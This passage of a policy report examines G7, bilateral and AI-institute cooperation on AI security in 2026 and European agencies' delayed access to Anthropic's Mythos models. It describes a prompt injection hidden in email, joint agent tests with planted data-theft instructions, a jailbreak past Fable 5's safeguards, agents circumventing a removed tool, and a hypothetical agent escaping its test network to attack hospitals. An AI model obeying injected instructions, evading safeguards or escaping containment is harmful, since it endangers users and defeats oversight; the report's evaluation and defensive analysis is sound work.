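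The G7 Cyber Expert Group also held exercises in April 2024, described in US Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Conducts Cross-Border Coordination Exercise in the Financial Sector* (2024), and on 18 May 2026. In the second, finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities responded to a simulated attack on every G7 jurisdiction at once, according to US Treasury (2026). They tested improvements from earlier simulations and adopted a long-term plan to hold such exercises more often. The cybersecurity agencies have not described any exercise of their own in the statements from their 2025 and 2026 meetings.

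At their summit in Evian in June, G7 leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cyber experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Finance ministers and central bankers met in Bangkok on 15 October, and the next day Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which officials talk through an invented crisis. The G7 had not set a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

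An exercise like this could reveal more than another statement. In September 2025, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) encouraged governments to monitor AI and deal with its risks early, which few people would dispute. In an exercise, a central banker might discover that the only person who knows whether a flaw is real works for an AI company in California, and that none of the participants can contact that person.

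### The October statement and the idea of a high-level group

The digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss AI security and the protection of children. France, as chair, then issued a statement on AI security. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) summarises the statement for Japanese readers, based on a provisional translation by Japan's communications ministry.

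In their May declaration, the ministers mentioned the risks of design flaws, security weaknesses and misuse by criminals or hostile states. The October statement adds the risk that unintended behaviour by frontier models could lead to a loss of control. The ministers also discussed what developers could do to find and reduce risks at every stage, including before they put a model on the market.

The passage on information is probably the most important for the agencies. It calls for G7 members to coordinate how they understand, identify and share information about the risks of frontier models and incidents involving them. The agencies' own declaration in May lacked something close to this. But the statement contains no procedure for this coordination. It refers instead to existing work by the network of AI institutes, standards bodies, the OECD and the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative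 in which developers voluntarily report how they manage risks. In October 2026, 31 organisations had answered the latest version of its questionnaire, compared with 19 for the first version in April 2025. Those reports are public, so they are unlikely to contain anything an agency would urgently need to know.

The ministers also considered ways to coordinate the G7's groups better, including a dedicated high-level group, but did not decide to create one. The group would connect the different tracks, especially if a serious problem with a frontier model developed quickly and affected several of them. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had said a month earlier that he had talked to his counterparts about an organisation to deal with AI safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). A coordinating group of existing officials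 would be a much smaller step than setting up such an organisation.

There is a good case for taking it. Suppose a new model can break into payment software that banks in all seven countries use. Finance officials need to know whether to disconnect the banks, and the cybersecurity agencies are looking for a fix. Digital ministers are asking the developer to restrict the model, while diplomats are trying to find out whether a hostile state has a copy. Each group has part of the information, and under the present arrangement those parts are combined only if each of the seven governments manages to do so at home. Senior officials in one meeting could also approve the release of information that an analyst would have to withhold.

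Still, a high-level group would not produce new evidence. If the developer shares its findings with only one government, and that government keeps them to itself, more senior people will be meeting without those findings. Governments would also have to prepare at home. 春夏冬 points out that Japan would need an arrangement across several ministries before it could send someone to take part from the beginning. The same must be true of most of the other governments.

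### The case for staying informal

The Cybersecurity Working Group benefits from having no treaty or duty to share information. Seven agencies and the Commission agreed on 50 technical elements in less than a year, without asking a parliament for approval. They can also revise the elements without reopening a treaty, which is useful because AI changes quickly.

Informality also helps the agencies work together when their governments disagree. In 2025 the G7 leaders failed to agree on a final communiqué because of disputes over geopolitics and trade, but they agreed on statements about AI and quantum technology. The Italian research institute IAI (2025) called this a "digital exception". The agencies endorsed their first paper on the AI template in spring 2025. Governments can more easily keep cooperating on a technical subject when none of them has to treat it as a concession, and they have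 less reason to refuse to join a group they can leave at any time.

People often say that officials speak more frankly in informal meetings, and this is plausible. The head of an agency might admit to six colleagues that her staff had missed an intruder for months, but she would be unlikely to want that in the minutes of an international organisation. Outsiders can't check whether the group's members are this frank, because the group publishes little about what they tell each other.

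The lack of a duty to share information is the most obvious objection, but it may not be the strongest. Cooperation in the EU's CSIRTs network has a legal basis, yet members can still withhold information that affects their essential security interests. A G7 treaty would almost certainly contain a similar exception, and governments would probably use it to withhold information about frontier models.

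Consensus does more damage, and probably explains both the missing element on autonomy and the sentence that welcomes regulation, policies and guidance alike. But it also gives the template some of its value, because a supplier can show the same list to customers in Berlin and Chicago, knowing that both governments' agencies accepted every element. A more ambitious text with only four signatures might have been better for security teams, but suppliers would then have had to deal with a rival version.

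The group's poor record-keeping is harder to defend. It has no permanent secretariat, and its papers are scattered over its members' websites. Canada's chairs referred readers to a Japanese site for the group's statement on connected devices. The first paper on the AI template is on German and Italian sites, and ANSSI published the declaration from Paris. When a new chair takes over in January, its staff rely on the previous chair's staff to explain what the other members have already rejected and why.

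The financial group avoids much of this without a treaty. Its chairs can stay on when the G7 presidency changes, and its members used their 2026 exercise to test improvements identified in earlier exercises. The cybersecurity agencies could copy this arrangement by choosing one chair for several years or keeping the outgoing chair on as a deputy, but they would first have to agree on which agency fills the role.

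## Agreements between two or three countries, and the network of AI institutes

Two agencies can work together on AI without waiting for the whole G7 to agree, by writing a paper, signing a memorandum or meeting regularly. AI institutes have made similar agreements with each other, and an international network of them tests models together. These arrangements are fairly easy to make, largely because hardly any of them require the parties to share anything.

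### What each kind of agreement lets an agency send

If Britain's NCSC learns that a new AI model can break into payment software that Japanese banks also use, what it is allowed to tell Japan's NCO depends mainly on British law and on whoever supplied the finding. Most agreements between the two countries would barely change this, though they could speed up the exchange.

The loosest kind of agreement is a recurring dialogue, in which diplomats usually lead the meetings and agency staff attend. There the NCSC could describe the problem in general terms and find out whom to call in Tokyo. In a joint statement, two governments or agencies publish a common position. They could use it to tell banks to check their payment software, but because it is public, they would probably not describe the flaw before a fix existed.

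A memorandum of understanding sets out what two bodies intend to do together, normally without legal force. It can name contacts and subjects and set rules for handling each other's information, so that staff can exchange unclassified findings and testing methods without asking for approval each time. A working arrangement is usually more specific and covers two agencies' day-to-day work, such as sending each other regular threat assessments. The term also has a legal meaning for ENISA, which needs the European Commission's approval to make a working arrangement with a foreign authority under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. Such an arrangement can't create legal obligations for the EU or its member states.

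The firmest agreements cover classified information and are usually binding treaties. Each government promises to protect the other's secrets as it would its own, show them only to people with security clearance, and respect originator control. Britain and Japan have had such an agreement since 2014. It would let the NCSC send secret evidence it otherwise couldn't, such as an intercepted message showing that hackers were already using the model. But it doesn't require the NCSC to send anything, and the NCSC would still need an AI company's consent if the finding came from the company's confidential tests.

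### Arrangements between two countries

The table compares the main arrangements, including the three-country ones and the American-Chinese channel. Very few have produced anything that an outsider can see.

| Parties | Who made it | Date | Is AI named? | Visible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | ANSSI and BSI | 2024 and August 2025 | Yes | Two papers of technical advice |
| EU and US | ENISA and CISA | December 2023 | Not among the main subjects | None on AI |
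| Japan and France | Foreign ministries, with agencies attending | Eighth meeting, 19 October 2026 | In a separate dialogue | Agreement to keep meeting |
| UK and US | Technology and commerce ministers, for the AI institutes | April 2024 | Yes | Joint tests of two models in late 2024 |
| UK and US | The two governments | 18 September 2025 | Yes | Little on AI testing |
| UK and Australia | Ministers, for the AI institutes | 25 May 2026 | Yes | None yet |
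| UK and Canada | The two governments | May 2024; renewed 13 October 2026 | Yes | None yet from the renewal |
| Australia, UK and US (AUKUS) | Heads of government; defence ministries run it | September 2021 | Yes, as a military technology | Trials of drones and other equipment |
| US, Japan and South Korea | Leaders; diplomats run the working group | August 2023 | Not as a main subject | Warnings about North Korean hackers and IT workers |
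| US and China | Leaders | September 2026 | Yes | Announcement of a dialogue and an incident channel |

France and Germany have produced the most joint work, although their agencies needed no special agreement to do so. In 2024, France's ANSSI and Germany's BSI published a paper on AI coding assistants, which suggest or write program code. The agencies warned that employees might paste confidential code into a prompt, and that an assistant might recommend a software package that does not exist. An attacker who notices the invented name can publish a malicious package under that name for programmers to install. The agencies advised companies to strengthen their code checks as programmers produced more code, because the assistants would otherwise save time on programming but create extra security work.

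Their second paper, which ANSSI dates to 11 August 2025, applied zero trust to language models. Under this approach to security, no user or component gets access merely because it is already inside the network. For example, an attacker might email a hidden instruction to forward a company's contracts to an employee whose AI assistant can read email and send files. If the system checks every action separately and treats the model's output as untrusted, it can block the transfer even if the model follows the instruction. The Five Eyes agencies recommended much the same for AI agents nine months later. Two agencies can evidently address a new subject early, but their paper contains general advice and no information about a current attack.

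ENISA and CISA signed their working arrangement during EU-US talks in December 2023. They planned to cooperate on training and awareness, compare how each side implements cybersecurity law, and share information about threats more systematically. AI was not one of the main subjects. ENISA can give CISA a summary of trends, but it would need a member state's agreement to pass on the details of a case, because national CSIRTs investigate most incidents in Europe.

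The Japan-France consultation is looser still. Officials met in Tokyo on 19 October 2026 for the eighth time, and the first in nearly three years, according to 日本時事新聞's *日仏サイバー協議、約3年ぶりに東京で開催* (2026). Ambassadors led both delegations, and the NCO and ANSSI took part. They discussed national strategies and help for countries with weaker defences, and agreed to continue. Japan's announcement includes no joint text, specific commitment or date for the next round.

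The two governments discuss AI in a new, separate high-level dialogue, which first met in Paris on 19 June. Officials talked about civilian and military uses of AI, and companies joined a second session. The separation makes sense for diplomats, but an AI-assisted break-in is relevant to both sets of talks. JPCERT/CC, a Japanese team that coordinates the response to incidents, attended the consultations in 2022 and 2023 but was not on the attendance list in 2026. Scheduling may explain this, and the two countries' technical teams can still contact each other directly.

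Britain has signed more agreements on testing AI. The British and Australian AI institutes agreed in May 2026 to share findings about frontier models, including how attackers and defenders could use them, and made staff exchanges possible, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. In October Britain and Canada renewed a partnership from 2024. They promised to share information regularly on capabilities, risks and test methods and to work on common security standards, but only to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

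In their agreement, Britain and Canada say they want to improve information-sharing "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The mention of Five Eyes channels is new. Most agreements between AI institutes cover research and evaluation but don't specify how staff would exchange a finding too dangerous to publish. But Britain and Canada don't explain who decides that a finding is sensitive enough for these channels, or whether the institutes' own staff can use them.

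### Britain and the United States

The agreement between the British and American AI institutes had the most ambitious model. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, signed it in April 2024 and, according to A-Team Insight, modelled it on the cooperation between GCHQ and the NSA. That was a lot to expect of a memorandum, since the two agencies had worked together for decades and the American institute had barely started work.

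In September 2025 the two governments signed a broader memorandum on technology. The White House announced in *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the institutes would work on measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. The memorandum also covers nuclear power, quantum computing and satellite timing.

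The technology deal creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to spend money. If the two governments can't agree on an end date, either can leave with 180 days' notice. The deal takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade deal, so its clause on AI testing depends on negotiations unrelated to AI. The United States paused the technology deal in December 2025 because of trade disputes, so the clause may never have taken effect. The institutes could continue to cooperate without the clause, as they did before it existed.

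In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had reviewed them. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) cites Politico in attributing the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The administration reversed the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters summary of a Telegraph report.

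Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days. They point out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on goodwill. The 2025 memorandum would not have solved this, because it did not promise access to models. Even a binding treaty between the two institutes would have helped only if it covered models that neither of them owns.

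### Three-country arrangements

AUKUS is a security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. A second strand covers advanced military technology, including AI, autonomous vehicles and cyber capabilities. In a trial in England in April 2023, the three countries flew drones that used AI to find military vehicles. They retrained the AI models during the flight and swapped them between the countries' drones.

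AI security plays little part in AUKUS. The defence ministries presumably have to protect their models from tampering, but their aim is to use AI on the battlefield, and they haven't published anything like the agencies' advice on AI agents. The three countries' cybersecurity agencies already cooperate through the Five Eyes, so they gain little from a second channel. AUKUS does have a binding agreement on secret information, but it covers naval nuclear propulsion and couldn't be used to share findings about language models.

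The work of the United States, Japan and South Korea is closer to what cybersecurity agencies do. After their leaders met at Camp David in August 2023, the three governments set up a working group on North Korea's cyber activities, which finance its weapons programmes. In January 2025 they blamed North Korean hackers for several large thefts of cryptocurrency. In August 2025 they warned companies about North Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false names, and mentioned AI tools as one way these workers disguise themselves. The three governments therefore treat AI as a tool that North Koreans use, and protecting AI systems or sharing tests of them is not a main part of their work together.

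The experience of the United States, Japan and South Korea also shows that a firm agreement can be politically fragile. In 2014 their defence ministries agreed to share secret information about North Korea's nuclear and missile threats, with the United States passing it between the other two. Japan and South Korea signed their own agreement in 2016. In 2019, during a dispute over trade and wartime history, South Korea announced that it would end that agreement, then changed its mind hours before it was due to expire. If the three governments want to exchange secret findings about AI models, they will probably need to extend these agreements or find another legal basis.

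### The American-Chinese incident channel

The United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue and an incident channel during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Less than three weeks earlier, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the term Donald Trump prefers to AI. The Chinese announcement refers to AI incidents.

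Despite the different names, the announcements are almost identical. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round of talks would take place in November, and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) quoted the White House's deadline as "by November". Neither government's short announcement defined an incident or named the office that would answer a call. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. This suggests that they see the AI channel mainly as a way to avoid misunderstandings.

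Such a channel can be useful even when neither side trusts the other. Suppose an AI agent being tested by an American company escapes its test network and starts breaking into computers at Chinese hospitals. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to the United States and might reasonably think it is a deliberate attack. If an American official called and said only that it was an accident, the Chinese would have little reason to believe it. But if the official also gave them the agent's internet addresses and promised that the traffic would stop within an hour, they could check both claims.

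Within the Five Eyes, an agency may act on a partner's warning before seeing the evidence. Between rivals, the most useful messages are those that the recipient can verify or that the sender would be foolish to invent. They also have to reveal little about how the sender got the information. For example, an American agency that had discovered a weakness in a Chinese model by spying would be unlikely to describe it to Beijing over the phone.

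Hotlines between governments have a mixed record. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk centres to exchange messages about cyber incidents, and to have their technical teams share information about malicious software. In October 2016 the American government used the link to warn Russia about interfering in the presidential election, but it is hard to know whether this changed anything. A hotline also depends on the other side answering, and China declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon.

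A government could also abuse the channel by calling a deliberate attack an accident, or by asking for time to investigate while the attack continued. That is a reason to check what the caller says, but not to give up the channel. It is a more serious problem if the call goes to diplomats or soldiers who don't quickly pass it on to technical teams. In the example, the Chinese hospitals need a technical team to block the addresses, and an American team needs to find the company that can switch the agent off.

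### The network of AI institutes

Most other international work on testing AI goes through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network began in November 2024, and *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) lists its ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy, both members of the G7, are represented only through the EU.

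The network used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members adopted the new name around the time of their December 2025 meeting in San Diego, and the UK became coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The network also refocused on the science of evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. That subject is narrower than AI safety and probably easier for the current American government to support. NIST (2026), the American standards body that houses the US institute, promised that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

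The members met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first document on best practice, which explains to independent evaluators how to choose tests, make results comparable, get a model to perform as well as it can, and keep proper records. Cybersecurity agencies would benefit indirectly. If two institutes test a model's hacking skills in different ways, an agency that receives both reports can't tell whether the model has improved or the test has become easier.

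### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint tests. American, British and Singaporean staff led a pilot in November 2024 and found that small changes in method could greatly change the results. The later exercises were largely attempts to understand why.

The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers the tests in English and nine other languages, including Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. Differences between languages matter for security because an attacker whose request is refused in English can translate it and try again.

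The third and largest exercise tested AI agents. The network released the results in July 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Singapore led the half that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The participants used 158 tasks, ten of them written by Kenya, and shared the translation from English into eight other languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the user's money or private data to someone else. The tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage.

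Singapore ran the tasks on a larger closed model and a smaller open-weight one. Two other models judged the agents' actions, and native speakers checked the judgements. In English, the agents passed about 40% of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for the larger model and 35% for the smaller one. In the earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversation, the highest pass rate was about 99%.

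The agents did not necessarily do harm in the other 60% of cases, because refusing an innocent task also counted as a failure, as did failing to complete some tasks because of a technical mistake. The models and subjects also differed from those in the earlier exercise. The finding about the automated judges is clearer. They disagreed with the human checkers in 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. An institute that relied on them would therefore tend to report that agents were safer than they were.

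The UK led the other half of the exercise, on hacking. British, Australian and EU staff ran two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on two public sets of tasks in which an agent must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Intercode has 79 tasks, and Cybench has 40 harder ones. The version of Cybench came from the American institute, although the United States did not take part in the exercise. The models got ten attempts at each task, and the testers then changed one setting at a time.

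| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Intercode tasks solved on some attempts but not others | 39 of 79 (49%) | 45 of 79 (57%) |
| Failed Cybench attempts that used up the text allowance | 81% | 19% |
| Text used on Intercode after removal of the Python tool | 13 times more | 120 times more |
| Effect of making answers more random | Success rate fell | Little change |

Model E often used up its text allowance, but doubling the allowance hardly helped, so it was probably repeating unproductive approaches. When the testers removed the tool for running Python, a programming language, the agents often ran Python through another tool. The same could happen if a company tries to make an agent safe by removing one of its tools.

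The first row may be the most useful for a cybersecurity agency. Suppose a model solves a task on one attempt in five. A tester who tries once will probably conclude that the model can't do it. But if attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An attacker who can try ten times without being noticed needs only one success, so a report that gives only the average success rate may understate the danger.

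Members had different roles. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the published record of all three exercises in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* They found that the leading institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing them, but found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, but Singapore ran and scored them. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

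Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in a test does not give an institute the power to carry out its own. They caution that Canada and Kenya may have chosen their roles and that the reports may leave things out. Canada is a rich country with a strong research community, so a lack of money probably doesn't fully explain its role. The division of roles matters for security because a Canadian agency that wants to know whether a foreign result applies to Canadian hospitals would need someone to repeat the test on the hospitals' software. The joint exercises don't show whether Canada's institute has the means to do so.

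### From a test result to a cybersecurity agency

Cybersecurity agencies could have done little with the published results of the third exercise. The testers hid the names of the models, so an agency could not have warned their users. Hiding the names also makes the results confusing, even for careful readers. In its shorter account, the AI Security Institute names Model F as the one sensitive to randomness, but in the full report and its data it is Model E. The participants also deliberately put methods ahead of findings about particular models. That was reasonable for researchers, but an agency needs to know which model can attack which software, under what conditions, and whether anyone has a fix.

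An institute that made such a discovery would probably not publish it. In a post for the network, the Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible about aims and methods, but recommended withholding sensitive material such as datasets for hacking tests. This is sensible, and it means institutes need a private way to share their most important findings.

Suppose Australia's institute finds that a new open-weight model can take over a type of controller used in water treatment. Its staff could tell the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which could warn the other Five Eyes agencies over secure systems the same day. New Zealand would get the warning even though it is not a member of the network. Germany's BSI would get it only if one of those agencies chose to forward it.

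The institute could also warn its counterparts in the network, but most of them, unlike France's, would then have to pass the warning to another department. The network's contact for Germany and Italy is the EU's AI Office, which also enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. An institute that had promised a developer confidentiality might therefore hesitate to tell the office what it had found, even if staff there could pass the warning to the BSI.

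The network's published work includes no procedure for urgent warnings of this kind, though one could be simple. Each member could name a contact at its cybersecurity agency, and the BSI and Italy's ACN, whose countries have no institute, could name their own. Members could agree on a short form that gives the model and version, the affected software, the number of attempts and successes, and a TLP label. The agencies could then handle the warning much as they handle a report of an unpatched flaw. But an institute would still have to test the model first, which for closed models requires the developer's permission.

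## Access to frontier models: the Mythos case

For much of 2026, European cybersecurity agencies could not get permission to test Claude Mythos Preview, the model that worried them most. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and gave it only to selected partners, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic alone decided who could use its strongest models until June, when the American government began deciding too.

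### From April to September

Twelve American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, were the core members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws before attackers do. About 40 other organisations also got access to Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model and published its results. Of the eight European national cybersecurity agencies Politico spoke to, only Germany's BSI said it had opened talks with Anthropic. BSI head Claudia Plattner said the talks had given her agency some insight into how the model worked, but no chance to test it.

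The Decoder blamed this mainly on the lack of a European body that could work with AI companies at the same technical level. The British institute had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and had tested at least 16 models. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but had struggled to fill senior posts and match private-sector pay. The lack of such a body is probably part of the explanation, but the BSI, which already certifies the security of products, didn't get the model either.

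In May, thirty members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access to Mythos. A parliamentary committee also invited Anthropic to a hearing, which the company declined because of the short notice. OpenAI, meanwhile, offered the European Commission access to a new model that could find and exploit flaws. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* attributes the offer to George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the company's talks with the Commission. Osborne said OpenAI had also started contacting member states.

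Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of the month. On 1 June Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) made Anthropic's offer to ENISA public. But the two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. This is difficult to settle because a model has to read a ministry's code to find flaws in it, and if the model runs on the company's servers, the code has to leave the ministry.

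On 9 June Anthropic launched two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They were the same model, but Fable had more safeguards and was open to the public. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the technology foreigners may receive, to bar anyone without American nationality from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

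The department acted because researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and might have let the model help with cyberattacks. Anthropic thought the order went further than the problem justified. Mythos 5 returned on 30 June, but only for a limited group of approved organisations. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic added more filters. ENISA, which had been close to getting access at the start of June, had to wait.

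On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it (AFP, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). Selected partners had received the model three months earlier (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). According to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026), ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra.

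ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, but to a Mythos model only five months after Anthropic's first announcement, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which never released Mythos to the public and had to stop all access in June. But the delay mattered, because AI's hacking capabilities would have doubled during those five months at the rate the British institute estimated in February. The institute put the doubling time at 4.7 months, and the models it tested in the spring were ahead of even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

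ENISA's access was also limited. It may use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic explained which safeguards were switched on in ENISA's version. If they block requests to attack a network, ENISA will find it hard to estimate what a hacker could do after getting past them.

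### Could the EU have demanded access?

On 2 August, the Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It could then demand access to models, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. In June, however, The Next Web wrote in *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* that the act had no mechanism to make an American company share its strongest model with European regulators.

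The disagreement seems to be about whether a restricted model counts as on the EU market. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released Mythos there. But under EU guidelines, even a model that a company uses only internally can count if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU, or affects people's rights there. The Commission could therefore have argued that Mythos was on the EU market, though Anthropic would have had grounds to contest this.

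Winning the argument might not have secured access in June. If the Commission had ordered Anthropic to give European officials access while the American order was in force, the company would have had to disobey one of the two orders. The AI Act also gives its powers to the Commission rather than ENISA, and they are meant for supervising AI companies, not for getting an agency a model it can use to search hospital software for flaws.

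### What access gives an agency that a briefing doesn't

An agency with access to a model can estimate for itself what the model can do. In *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, NCSC New Zealand told organisations that "Anthropic says" Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks. The wording was honest, but it gave readers no information beyond what Anthropic had already announced. By contrast, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, could say that his government had tested the model and already acted on what it found.

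An agency that runs its own tests can also answer questions specific to its country. For example, the BSI could test whether Mythos can break into the type of network that German town halls use by copying that network onto isolated machines and having the model attack it. A company briefing is unlikely to cover this, because Anthropic has little reason to know how those networks are set up.

Learning early about flaws in national systems may be more valuable. In its first month, Glasswing's partners found over 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws, according to The Next Web, in software that European banks and governments also use. The European Central Bank was worried enough to call euro-area banks together. When Anthropic reports a flaw to the software's maintainers, they can fix it for European users too. But a European agency outside the programme may not know about the flaw until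 the fix appears, and so can't disconnect a vulnerable system in the meantime.

Without access to Mythos, some software would never be searched for vulnerabilities. An American technology company has little reason to search an Italian region's patient records system, for example, though the system matters a great deal in Italy. ENISA's access helps with such software only if member states may send it their code, or if it may pass the results back to them. The Next Web expected limits on sharing with member states to be a difficult point in the negotiations.

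Agencies can also trade their findings. Interviews by the UN's disarmament research institute have shown that some national security teams share information only in return for something. An agency that has run its own tests can offer a partner results the partner lacks, while one that has only attended a company's briefing has little to offer and may have promised not to repeat what it heard. So far, there is no public evidence that agencies trade test results in this way.

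Agencies need money and staff to benefit from access. The British institute allowed Mythos up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on a simulated network. Glasswing participants paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attempt that used the whole allowance would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. An agency can afford that, but it may find it harder to hire people who can build a realistic test network and judge what the model did. ENISA's own secure testing platform, which it is developing with the Commission's research centre, was not due until the end of 2026.

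### What Britain could pass on

The terms of the British institute's access to Mythos do not seem to be public, so what follows is partly guesswork. Suppose the institute's staff watched the model take over a test network, and the NCSC wanted to tell the BSI about it.

The institute published the score and the number of attempts, which are its own observations. A full record of the attack would be more sensitive, because Anthropic's model wrote much of it and a reader might learn from it how to repeat the attack. The institute would therefore probably need Anthropic's consent to share it. If the model had found an unrepaired flaw in real software, the software's maintainers would also expect a say in who learned of the flaw and when. The institute could not lend the BSI the model itself.

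American rules added to the uncertainty. The Commerce Department did not publish its June order, which Anthropic described as a ban on access by foreign nationals. Under such a ban, a German official could not use Mythos 5 but could presumably read a British report about it. However, export controls can also cover technical information, so a cautious lawyer might have advised the institute to send nothing until the US government clarified the order.

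The institute depends on companies' goodwill for access to new models, and a company that learned its confidential results had reached Berlin might not provide another. That access was already less secure than it had looked in April. An insider told Techzine that the institute did not get Mythos 5.1 either. A White House request interrupted the institute's access to new models for a time that autumn.

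### What the institute published

Even so, the British told the public quite a lot. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* names the model, whereas participants in the international network's joint tests withheld model names. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete a year earlier.

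They then gave it "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", includes industrial equipment. Mythos failed to complete it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

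The table shows how results on these simulated networks, which the institute calls cyber ranges, changed during the year. The May figures come from *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

| Published | Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
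| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The improvement on The Last Ones between April and May may be due to chance. The two versions together succeeded nine times in twenty attempts. If they were equally good, the newer one would get six or more of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The results on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. An agency with access to the model could settle the question by running another fifty attempts, but an agency without access has to rely on the numbers in the report.

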